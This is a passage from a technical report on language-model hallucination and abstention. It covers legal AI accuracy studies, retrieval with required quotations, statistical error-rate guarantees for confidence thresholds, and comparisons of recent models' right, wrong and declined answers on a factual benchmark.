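Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It suggested that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. Such questions may explain part of the gap, since 22 of the 202 questions had false premises and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. But the tools did best on the questions with false premises, and error rates were also high on ordinary legal research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The company has not published its questions or grades, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to a lawyer's experience.

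LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* treats the study as good news, repeats the promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" and says the product does not replace a lawyer's judgement. The company had explained elsewhere that it promised only that linked citations were real, not that the product was perfect. The Missouri answer would satisfy this promise, because the decision it cites exists.

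LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study examined older products. Vals AI's later test, *VLAIR* (2025), does not settle whether those products have improved, because its results include neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. It put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published.

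LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of one another and above the lawyers. Alexi reports that it was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers, and that it responded to 99% of the questions, while ChatGPT failed to respond four times as often. By these figures, about a fifth of Alexi's answers contained an error. The products might have done better by declining more questions, but the published scores do not show how well they could have chosen which ones to decline.

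### Having the evidence and declining without it

Retrieval can lower the error rate in two ways. When a system would otherwise answer wrongly, retrieval can supply the evidence for a correct answer, or the system can decline to answer because there is no evidence. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, October 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two effects. It describes Munin, a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. Munin lets a language model search a collection of papers repeatedly and read whole papers. The component that reads a paper has to quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none.

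One experiment tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on 199 questions about biology papers from the LitQA2 test. Without any documents, the model had a selective risk of 51.8% and coverage of 84.4%. With the full research system, which could also search the web, selective risk fell to 10.4% and coverage to 62.8%. This comparison shows the effect of adding the whole system, not of restricting the model to a fixed set of documents.

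Fischer and colleagues also tested two setups without web access. In one, the model received the five documents that best matched the question and had to reply at once. In the other, it could use Munin's search and reading tools on the local collection, which contained the source paper for every question. The table gives the number of questions, calculated from the published rates, for gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. "Unanswered" includes replies that stopped before giving an answer.

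| Model and setup | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, no documents | 81 | 87 | 31 | 84% | 52% |
| gpt-oss, five documents | 20 | 5 | 174 | 13% | 20% |
| gpt-oss, Munin, local papers | 96 | 20 | 83 | 58% | 17% |
| gpt-oss, Munin, papers and web | 112 | 13 | 74 | 63% | 10% |
| Qwen, no documents | 77 | 114 | 8 | 96% | 60% |
| Qwen, five documents | 42 | 58 | 99 | 50% | 58% |
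| Qwen, Munin, local papers | 132 | 12 | 55 | 72% | 8% |
| Qwen, Munin, papers and web | 174 | 10 | 15 | 92% | 5% |

With the full system, gpt-oss gave 74 fewer wrong answers than without documents. It also gave 31 more right ones and left 43 more questions unanswered, so declining accounts for somewhat more than half of the reduction. (The paper calls the 112 right answers "additional", but its accuracy figures show that 112 is the total.)

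Some of gpt-oss's correct answers must have been new, because declining alone could not have lowered its selective risk to 10%. If it had kept its original answers and withheld 43 of the wrong ones, it would have had 81 right answers and 44 wrong ones, a selective risk of 35% at the same coverage.

With the full system, Qwen gave 104 fewer wrong answers, almost entirely because the evidence helped it answer correctly. It gave 97 more right answers and left only 7 more questions unanswered. Restricted to local papers, gpt-oss gave 67 fewer wrong answers, mostly because it declined to answer more often. It gave only 15 more right answers, an increase that could be due to chance.

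The models answered fewer questions correctly with five documents than with none. Qwen declined half of the questions, apparently because the abstracts it received lacked the requested details, and its selective risk hardly changed. The models that Joren and colleagues tested had declined less often when they received passages. Adding text can therefore make a model decline more or less often, depending on the model and the instructions. In this setup, 162 of gpt-oss's replies ended without a final answer, so its low coverage was mostly due to a malfunction.

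Fischer and colleagues tested whether Munin declines to answer when it lacks the evidence. They asked it 50 of the questions twice without web access, once with the source papers in the collection and once after removing them. Qwen3.8 answered 27 correctly with the papers. Without them, it declined 24 of those, answered 2 correctly and got 1 wrong. Of the 20 questions gpt-oss answered correctly with the papers, it declined 16 without them, answered 2 correctly and got none wrong, and the other 2 responses were unclassified.

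This caution also loses some right answers, because a model may know an answer that is missing from its documents. Without any documents, Qwen3.8 answered 39% of the 199 questions correctly and 57% wrongly. With Munin but without the source papers, it answered about 4% of the 50 questions correctly and 4% wrongly. If the two sets are equally difficult, declining without evidence lost about 35 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 53 wrong ones. Declining was worthwhile if a wrong answer did at least two thirds as much harm as a right one did good, which is likely in research.

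Requiring a quotation does not prevent misreading. In a separate check, about 9% of the reading component's answers quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. Fischer and colleagues also describe a model that gives the wrong identification number for a paper. If the number belongs to another real paper, the system reads that paper and quotes it accurately, and none of its checks detects the mistake. They let the model refer to papers by title because a person reading the system's log can recognise a wrong title but not a wrong number.

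## Can a maximum error rate be guaranteed?

A system with a low error rate on past questions may have a higher one in use. Statistical methods can set an upper limit on the error rate in use, but the limit holds only with a chosen probability and only for questions drawn from the same source as those used to set it. These methods need a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that the developers did not use to train the model or its confidence score.

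### Testing a fixed threshold

Suppose an operator fixes the threshold in advance and tests the system on a random sample of questions, and the system answers 299 of them, all correctly. If the true selective risk were 1%, the chance of getting all 299 right would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%, and at any higher risk it would be smaller. The operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 1%. To claim with the same confidence that it is below 5%, 59 answers are enough if all are correct.

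The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the test is, not how likely a particular system is to meet the limit. If many operators tested systems that exceed the limit, at most 5% of those systems would pass. Only answered questions count, so a system with 20% coverage needs about 1,500 questions to produce 299 answers.

This test often fails good systems. One with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row. The operator can allow one error by collecting 473 answers instead. In general, if $k$ of $n$ answers are wrong, the limit $b$ is the solution of

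$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $b$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee, here 5%. The solution for $b$ is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 10 errors in 200 answers, the observed error rate is 5% and the bound is 8.3%. Hoeffding's bound, $k/n+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, is easier to calculate but gives 13.7%.

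### Choosing the threshold on the same questions

Most operators want the threshold with the highest coverage that still meets the limit. If they try many thresholds on the same questions, an unsafe one may pass by luck. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing an unsafe threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. A simple correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 1% limit then requires 597 correct answers in a row instead of 299.

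In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) keep this correction small by trying few thresholds. They sort the calibration examples by confidence and calculate the bound using the middle example's confidence as the threshold. If the bound is below the target, they try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, so they divide $\delta$ by 13.

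They tested the method on image classifiers with $\delta$ set to 0.1%. The table shows some of the results on new images.

| Images | Target risk | Achieved risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.4% | 60% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
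| ImageNet | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |

The achieved risk stayed below the target in every reported test, but the published limits are too low for the stated confidence of 99.9%. At the 2% target on CIFAR-100, the classifier answered 1,005 calibration images and got 12 wrong. The formula above, with $\delta$ divided by 13 to correct for trying several thresholds, gives a limit of about 3%. Even without that correction, a limit of 2% corresponds to a confidence of about 96%. The method is valid, but a true 99.9% guarantee would have had lower coverage than the table shows.

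### Limiting wrong answers per question

Conformal methods treat a new question as one more draw from the calibration set. They assume that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new questions is equally likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses a conformal method to decide when Google's Gemini Pro should decline to answer. The model answered each question once, then ten more times, and estimated how many of the ten answers matched the first. The system declined if the estimate was below a threshold.

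Let $n$ be the number of calibration questions, including those the system declines, and $k$ the number it answers wrongly. For a limit $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system answers the new question wrongly. With 800 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may make up to 79 errors. With 15 questions and a limit of 5%, even zero errors give $1/16$, or 6.25%, so the system has to decline every question.

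This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might draw, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold with a chosen probability. The guarantee limits wrong answers per question asked (the generalised risk described earlier), not per question answered (the selective risk). The table shows why this difference matters, using approximate results per 100 trivia questions, calculated from the study's averages with 800 calibration questions.

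| Limit | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74 | 14 | 12 | 16% |
| 10% | 28 | 7 | 65 | 20% |

The stricter limit halved the number of wrong answers, but it removed so many right ones that a larger share of the remaining answers was wrong. A user who relies on the system's answers would have been better off with the looser limit.

How much the system can answer within the limit depends on the confidence score. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replaced the estimated number of matches with a plain count, the system declined every trivia question at the 10% limit. Apparently, even the strictest possible count led to wrong answers on about 12% of all questions, so the system could only meet the limit by answering nothing. On another set of questions, which often have long answers, the system could answer 67% within a 5% limit when the score was the estimated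 number of matches, and 39% when it was the probability of the answer's wording.

### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer may contain one false claim among many true ones, and withholding the whole answer would lose the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that removes only the doubtful claims. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. Each claim's score is the number of times it appears in five further answers to the same question. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

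To set the threshold, they marked every claim in the calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims, then sorted these thresholds from lowest to highest. With 50 answers and a target of 80%, the method uses the 41st threshold, because $51\times0.8$ is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. A new answer's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in this order, so the chance that its remaining claims are all true is at least 80%.

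Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. The system had to remove roughly half of the claims to raise this share to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, removing a tenth of the claims had a similar effect.

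An answer with no claims counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that an answer is useful. In one example, GPT-4 made a mistake with powers of the imaginary number $i$ and got the wrong total. The filter removed the false statements and left some correct steps without a solution. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a 2025 follow-up, points out that the method judges each claim separately. The method can therefore keep a true step in a proof after deleting the step that justified it.

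This guarantee also holds on average. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 marked answers for each kind of question and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of fully correct answers matched the target on average but varied from split to split, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### Confidence intervals for language models

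Methods differ in what they limit, so their results are not directly comparable, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper adds that a score's ability to rank errors does not by itself establish an error rate for the accepted answers.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit selective risk itself. They calculate the Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound for each threshold and choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the limit. They measure confidence by the semantic entropy of ten answers. They split each dataset in half 100 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table gives some of their results with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Risk and coverage are averages over the splits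 in which some threshold met the limit.

| Questions and model | Risk if it answers all | Limit | Achieved risk | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 5% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 10% | 8.6% | 52% | 0 |
| Common sense, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 61% | 0 |
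| Common sense, Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 |
| Common sense, Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13% | 0 |

With the limit set at 5%, Vicuna 13B's average error rate was above 5% across the 14 splits that produced a threshold. The guarantee allows this because a split with no threshold counts as a success. When thresholds are hard to find, the few that pass are more likely to have passed by luck.

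The choice of bound greatly affected coverage. On trivia questions with a 5% error limit, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. With the same answers and scores, the Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split for four of the seven.

The mathematical guarantee does not fully cover these experiments. Dong and Shinnou divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds in their theorem but not in their experiments. They justify omitting the division by citing fixed-sequence testing, which starts from the safest threshold and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, so no division is necessary. But their published algorithm checks every threshold, even after a failure, and keeps the loosest one that passes.

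Any such guarantee also depends on how the operator marks the calibration answers. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. If the rule accepts wrong answers, the true error rate can exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their automatic marking by hand on 100 question–answer pairs and concluded that it could understate the error rate by up to 1 percentage point on trivia and 5 points on the questions with longer answers.

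Random marking mistakes have the opposite effect when most answers are right, because they mostly mark right answers as wrong. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of their calibration marks at random, coverage fell from 85% to 57% and selective risk fell from 7.0% to 2.8%.

### Separate limits for groups of questions

A limit on the overall error rate allows a higher rate on some kinds of questions if the rate on others is low enough. Salem and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, with difficulty based on the model's confidence. If a question fails its group's threshold, the system can still answer it under a general threshold for the remaining questions. To make all the limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, they divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

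They tested three models on school science questions with a limit of 10%, splitting the questions in half 500 times.

| Model | Thresholds | Achieved risk | Coverage | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | One | 7.0% | 85% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | By group | 1.8% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One | 6.7% | 70% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By group | 2.0% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | One | 5.4% | 29% | 9% |
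| Gemma 3 4B | By group | 2.5% | 8% | 3% |

With one threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in more than the 5% of splits that the guarantee allows. Salem and colleagues searched 100 possible thresholds without correcting for the number tried, which is a likelier cause than the one they give, the small calibration set of about 586 questions. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a sample of any size. The error rate on the test half also varies by chance, so it can exceed 10% even when the true rate is lower.

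Group thresholds lowered the risk mainly by reducing coverage. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until the system answered the same share of questions, it protected the worst-off group about as well. For Qwen, the error rate in that group exceeded the limit in 1% of splits with either method. Group thresholds still have the advantage of setting a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas an operator using a single threshold would not know how far to tighten it.

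Guaranteeing a separate error limit for each group also requires more data. For a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, a single fixed threshold needs at least 29 answers without an error. With 57 groups, each group needs at least 67 error-free answers for the 95% confidence to hold across all groups together.

### When the questions change

Suppose a system has a selective risk of 1% on the questions its operator tested, and a tenth of the answers it gives now concern a new domain where it is wrong 40% of the time. Its overall selective risk becomes

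$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times40\%=4.9\%$$

An error rate of 40% is realistic, since Kamath and colleagues' best method had about that rate on out-of-domain questions. The calibration was correct, but its guarantee did not apply to the new questions. Out-of-domain detection can reduce how many such questions the system answers, but the guarantee does not limit how many the detector will miss.

The error rate can also rise when the types of questions stay the same but their proportions change. Salem and colleagues set a confidence threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with this single threshold, but never with a separate threshold for each group. The test was biased against the single threshold because the confidence scores used to set it also defined the difficulty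 groups. When another model's scores defined difficulty, Qwen still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with one threshold and 2% with separate ones.

Limiting the selective risk of each group works even if the mix of groups changes, because the overall selective risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks. If every group stays below 10%, so does any mixture of them. This does not help when questions come from a new domain that belongs to none of the groups, or when the error rate within a group rises.

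Reweighting is another way to correct for a change in proportions. If 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are easy and 200 are hard, but users now ask equal numbers of each, the operator can give each easy question a weight of 0.625 and each hard one a weight of 2.5. The uneven weights make the estimate less precise, roughly as if the set had only 640 questions. The method requires the operator to know the new proportions and assumes that the error rate for each kind of question has not changed. It cannot correct for a new kind of question that is missing from the calibration set.

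New calibration questions can be more useful than reweighted old ones. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from university-level exam questions to school science questions, the old threshold gave 29% coverage, and reweighting the old questions raised it to 38%. A threshold set on 100 marked questions from the new test gave 56%, and one set on 500 gave 70%. With only 25 new questions, no threshold could meet the 10% limit, because that requires at least 29 right answers.

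A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the system changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Selective risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold for the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. An operator therefore has to recalibrate after changing the prompt or the model.

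### Why a guarantee does not improve the ranking

All these methods choose a point on an existing risk–coverage curve. They don't change which answers rank highest, so a system with a poor confidence score can meet the limit only by declining almost every question. Salem and colleagues compared several scores on the same set of Qwen's answers to the science questions. The model answered 85% of questions within the 10% limit when the score was the probability of the chosen option, but only 5% when the score came from a probe of its internal activity.

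Qwen was right on 87.4% of these questions. If its ranking had placed every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 97% of the questions with a selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) of 10%. A ranking no better than random would have left the expected error rate at 12.6% however many questions Qwen answered, so it could have met the limit only by answering none.

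More calibration questions bring the bound closer to the system's true error rate on the questions it answers. The operator can then choose a looser threshold, which raises coverage, but only until the true error rate reaches the limit.

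## Do larger and newer models get a better tradeoff?

A new model has its own risk–coverage curve, while a statistical guarantee only selects a point on an existing one. The leading models of autumn 2026 have much better curves than those of a year earlier. Much of the improvement comes from more factual knowledge. Some of these models also seem better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct. However, a change in a published "hallucination rate" may only mean that a model declines to answer more or less often than its predecessor.

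### Early findings on model size

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was true. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and they improved further when given several of their other attempts before judging one. The answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were right considerably more often than its answers overall, so withholding the rest would have lowered its selective risk.

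When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both got worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the models were right.

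The models differed in little except size, so size probably caused the improvement in ranking. But most of the tests used models that were trained only to predict text. Later training can make confidence scores less reliable, as it did with GPT-4, so a large chatbot may not rank its answers as well as the model it was built from.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science, and classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but avoided far fewer questions, so a larger share of their failures were wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked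 the answers to hard questions often accepted wrong ones.

A model that lowers its threshold gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The results of Zhou and colleagues are therefore compatible with better knowledge and unchanged or improved ranking. The avoidant responses also included irrelevant text. An early model that replied to a sum with such text did not do so because it recognised a gap in its knowledge, so giving fewer of these responses does not make a later model less cautious.

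### Reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets containing questions that a model should decline. Some of these questions have no known answer, some omit necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or outdated facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering were on average 24% worse at declining, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written instruction about when to decline helped but did not solve the problem.

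This is consistent with the finding that larger models rank their answers better. Size lowers the error rate mainly by giving a model more knowledge, which can correct a wrong answer about a treaty but can't supply a number missing from a maths problem. AbstentionBench leaves out this effect because it mostly tests whether a model notices a fault in the question.

The decline after reasoning training probably comes more from the rewards than from the reasoning. If every training question has an answer and training rewards only right answers, a model isn't taught to withhold an answer. Damani and colleagues' model also reasoned before answering, yet it ranked its answers better when its reward included a penalty for miscalibration.

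Longer reasoning seems to have a small effect on questions that test knowledge, since it can't recover a fact that the model never learned. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Claude Opus 5 answered 61% of the company's factual questions correctly at the highest reasoning setting and 60% at the next highest. The company's combined scores, explained below, imply 24 and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, respectively.

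### How AA-Omniscience works

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, the company's test of models' factual knowledge without documents or tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The developers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

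One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table as not attempted. The grading is sometimes strict. If the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" counts as wrong. But if a question asks who proposed a thought experiment, a reply of "I don't know" followed by two suggested philosophers counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

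The model is instructed to give just the answer, and to say so clearly if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instruction includes no penalty or confidence threshold.

With $R$ right answers, $P$ partly correct ones, $W$ wrong ones and $D$ declined questions out of $N$, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac RN,\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{P+W+D},\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{R-W}{N}$$

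The index, since renamed the Net Score, subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so by Chow's rule a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that follows the instruction strictly and answers only when it is 90% sure would lower its score.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer fully correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. Unlike selective risk, it leaves out the right answers and counts the declined questions. If partly correct answers are ignored, accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$ together give both coverage and selective risk:

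$$\text{coverage}=a+h(1-a),\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{h(1-a)}{a+h(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to four models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. The figures for Claude 4.1 Opus come from its accuracy and its index score of 4.8, the highest at the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 56% | −10 |
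| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 67% | 46% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 38% | 58% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. However, it could answer so few questions correctly that most of the answers it gave were wrong, a larger share than for any of the other three. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question.

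The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 68 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is the 22 wrong answers divided by the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 69%. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%.

This affects the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of the overall Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. The additional right answer in the example adds 0.10 points through accuracy and removes 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so it slightly lowers the model's overall score.

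### The leading models in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. The table converts results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* into answers per 100 questions, again ignoring partly correct answers. The last three columns give the score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

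| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 90% | 24% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 63% | 7% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The row for Fable 5.1 is calculated from its accuracy of 68% and Net Score of 46, and the row for Carbon from its Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. The row for Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, is less certain because it assumes a Net Score just under the third-placed model's 46. If Argon's Net Score is lower than assumed, its coverage is also lower and its selective risk is higher. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a Net Score of 48. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so at most about 21% of its answers were wrong.

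Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty above about 0.5 per wrong answer. Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of about 4. A user who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, and one who acts on answers without checking them should prefer either Gemini model.

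The lowest selective risk that available systems reach at a given level of coverage fell substantially in a year. At around 90% coverage, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong in November 2025, compared with 24% of Fable 5.1's in autumn 2026. At around 65% coverage, the share of wrong answers fell from 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the first, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

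One reason to discount the gain a little is that the developers chose the original questions partly because they were hard for the models of 2025. A later model can do better on such a set because its gaps in knowledge are different, even if they are no smaller overall. But the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, which is too large a gain for question selection to explain much of it.

### Knowledge or ranking?

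At 90% coverage, a model declines only 10% of questions, so how well it ranks its answers by confidence has little effect on its error rate. The fall in error rate from 56% to 24% at this coverage must therefore come almost entirely from greater knowledge.

At 63% coverage, ranking matters more. Suppose Carbon would have got 68% of the questions right if it had answered them all, the same as Fable 5.1's accuracy. If it had answered a random 63% of the questions, 32% of its answers would have been wrong, compared with the actual figure of 7%.

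We can roughly estimate the AUROC from a single operating point if we assume that the model's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, and that the model would have got a certain share of the declined questions right. GPT-5-mini was right on about 9% of the additional SimpleQA questions it answered when told to guess, so 10% is a reasonable low guess for that share and 30% a high one. On these assumptions, the AUROC is between 0.66 and 0.83 for Claude 4.1 Opus, between 0.77 and 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1, and between 0.93 and 0.97 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

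Fable 5.1's range is roughly what Yona and colleagues found in earlier studies. To reach Carbon's operating point by withholding its least confident answers, Fable 5.1 would have to drop 17 of its 22 wrong answers and only 9 of its 68 right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. So Carbon's advantage at low coverage probably comes from more than a stricter threshold. But this estimate rests on assumptions that nobody has checked for these models, and direct evidence would require getting the models to answer the questions they declined.

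Carbon may rank its answers this well only on questions like these. A developer can train a model to decline short factual questions, and the confidence scores and thresholds tested earlier often failed when applied to a different set of questions.

### Comparing each model with the one before it

Lowering a model's confidence threshold moves it along its risk–coverage curve and never reduces the number of right answers or the number of wrong ones. So if a new model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than its predecessor, it must have a better curve. If it gives more of both or fewer of both, the only difference may be the threshold.

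The table applies this test to four pairs of models on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Figures are per 100 questions, and "Declined" includes partly correct answers.

| Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 58 → 62 | 39 → 19 | 3 → 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 → 55 | 40 → 22 | 6 → 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 46 → 56 | 19 → 22 | 34 → 22 |
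| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65 → 67 | 22 → 24 | 13 → 9 |

GPT-6 Astra clearly has a better curve than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. The table uses an assumed rise in accuracy from 58% to 62%, which puts Astra at 81% coverage and 24% selective risk, but any similar starting point leads to the same conclusion. Sol answered nearly every question, so it could not have matched Astra's number of right answers at any threshold, and at least part of the gain therefore comes from greater knowledge. It is unclear how much of the fall in errors came from better ranking, because Sol might also have avoided many errors while losing few right answers if it had declined more often.

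Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much a model can gain just by declining to answer more often. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports similar accuracy for the two models, 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's index score was 33 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

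The newer Gemini thus gave about 18 fewer wrong answers and roughly as many right ones. It could have done so without knowing more or ranking its answers better. If hardly any of Gemini 3 Pro's least confident answers were right, a higher confidence threshold would have had nearly the same effect. Yona and colleagues are right that raising the threshold doesn't make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but users benefit either way. A model that answers 94% of hard questions and gets 43% of those answers wrong has too low a threshold for almost any purpose.

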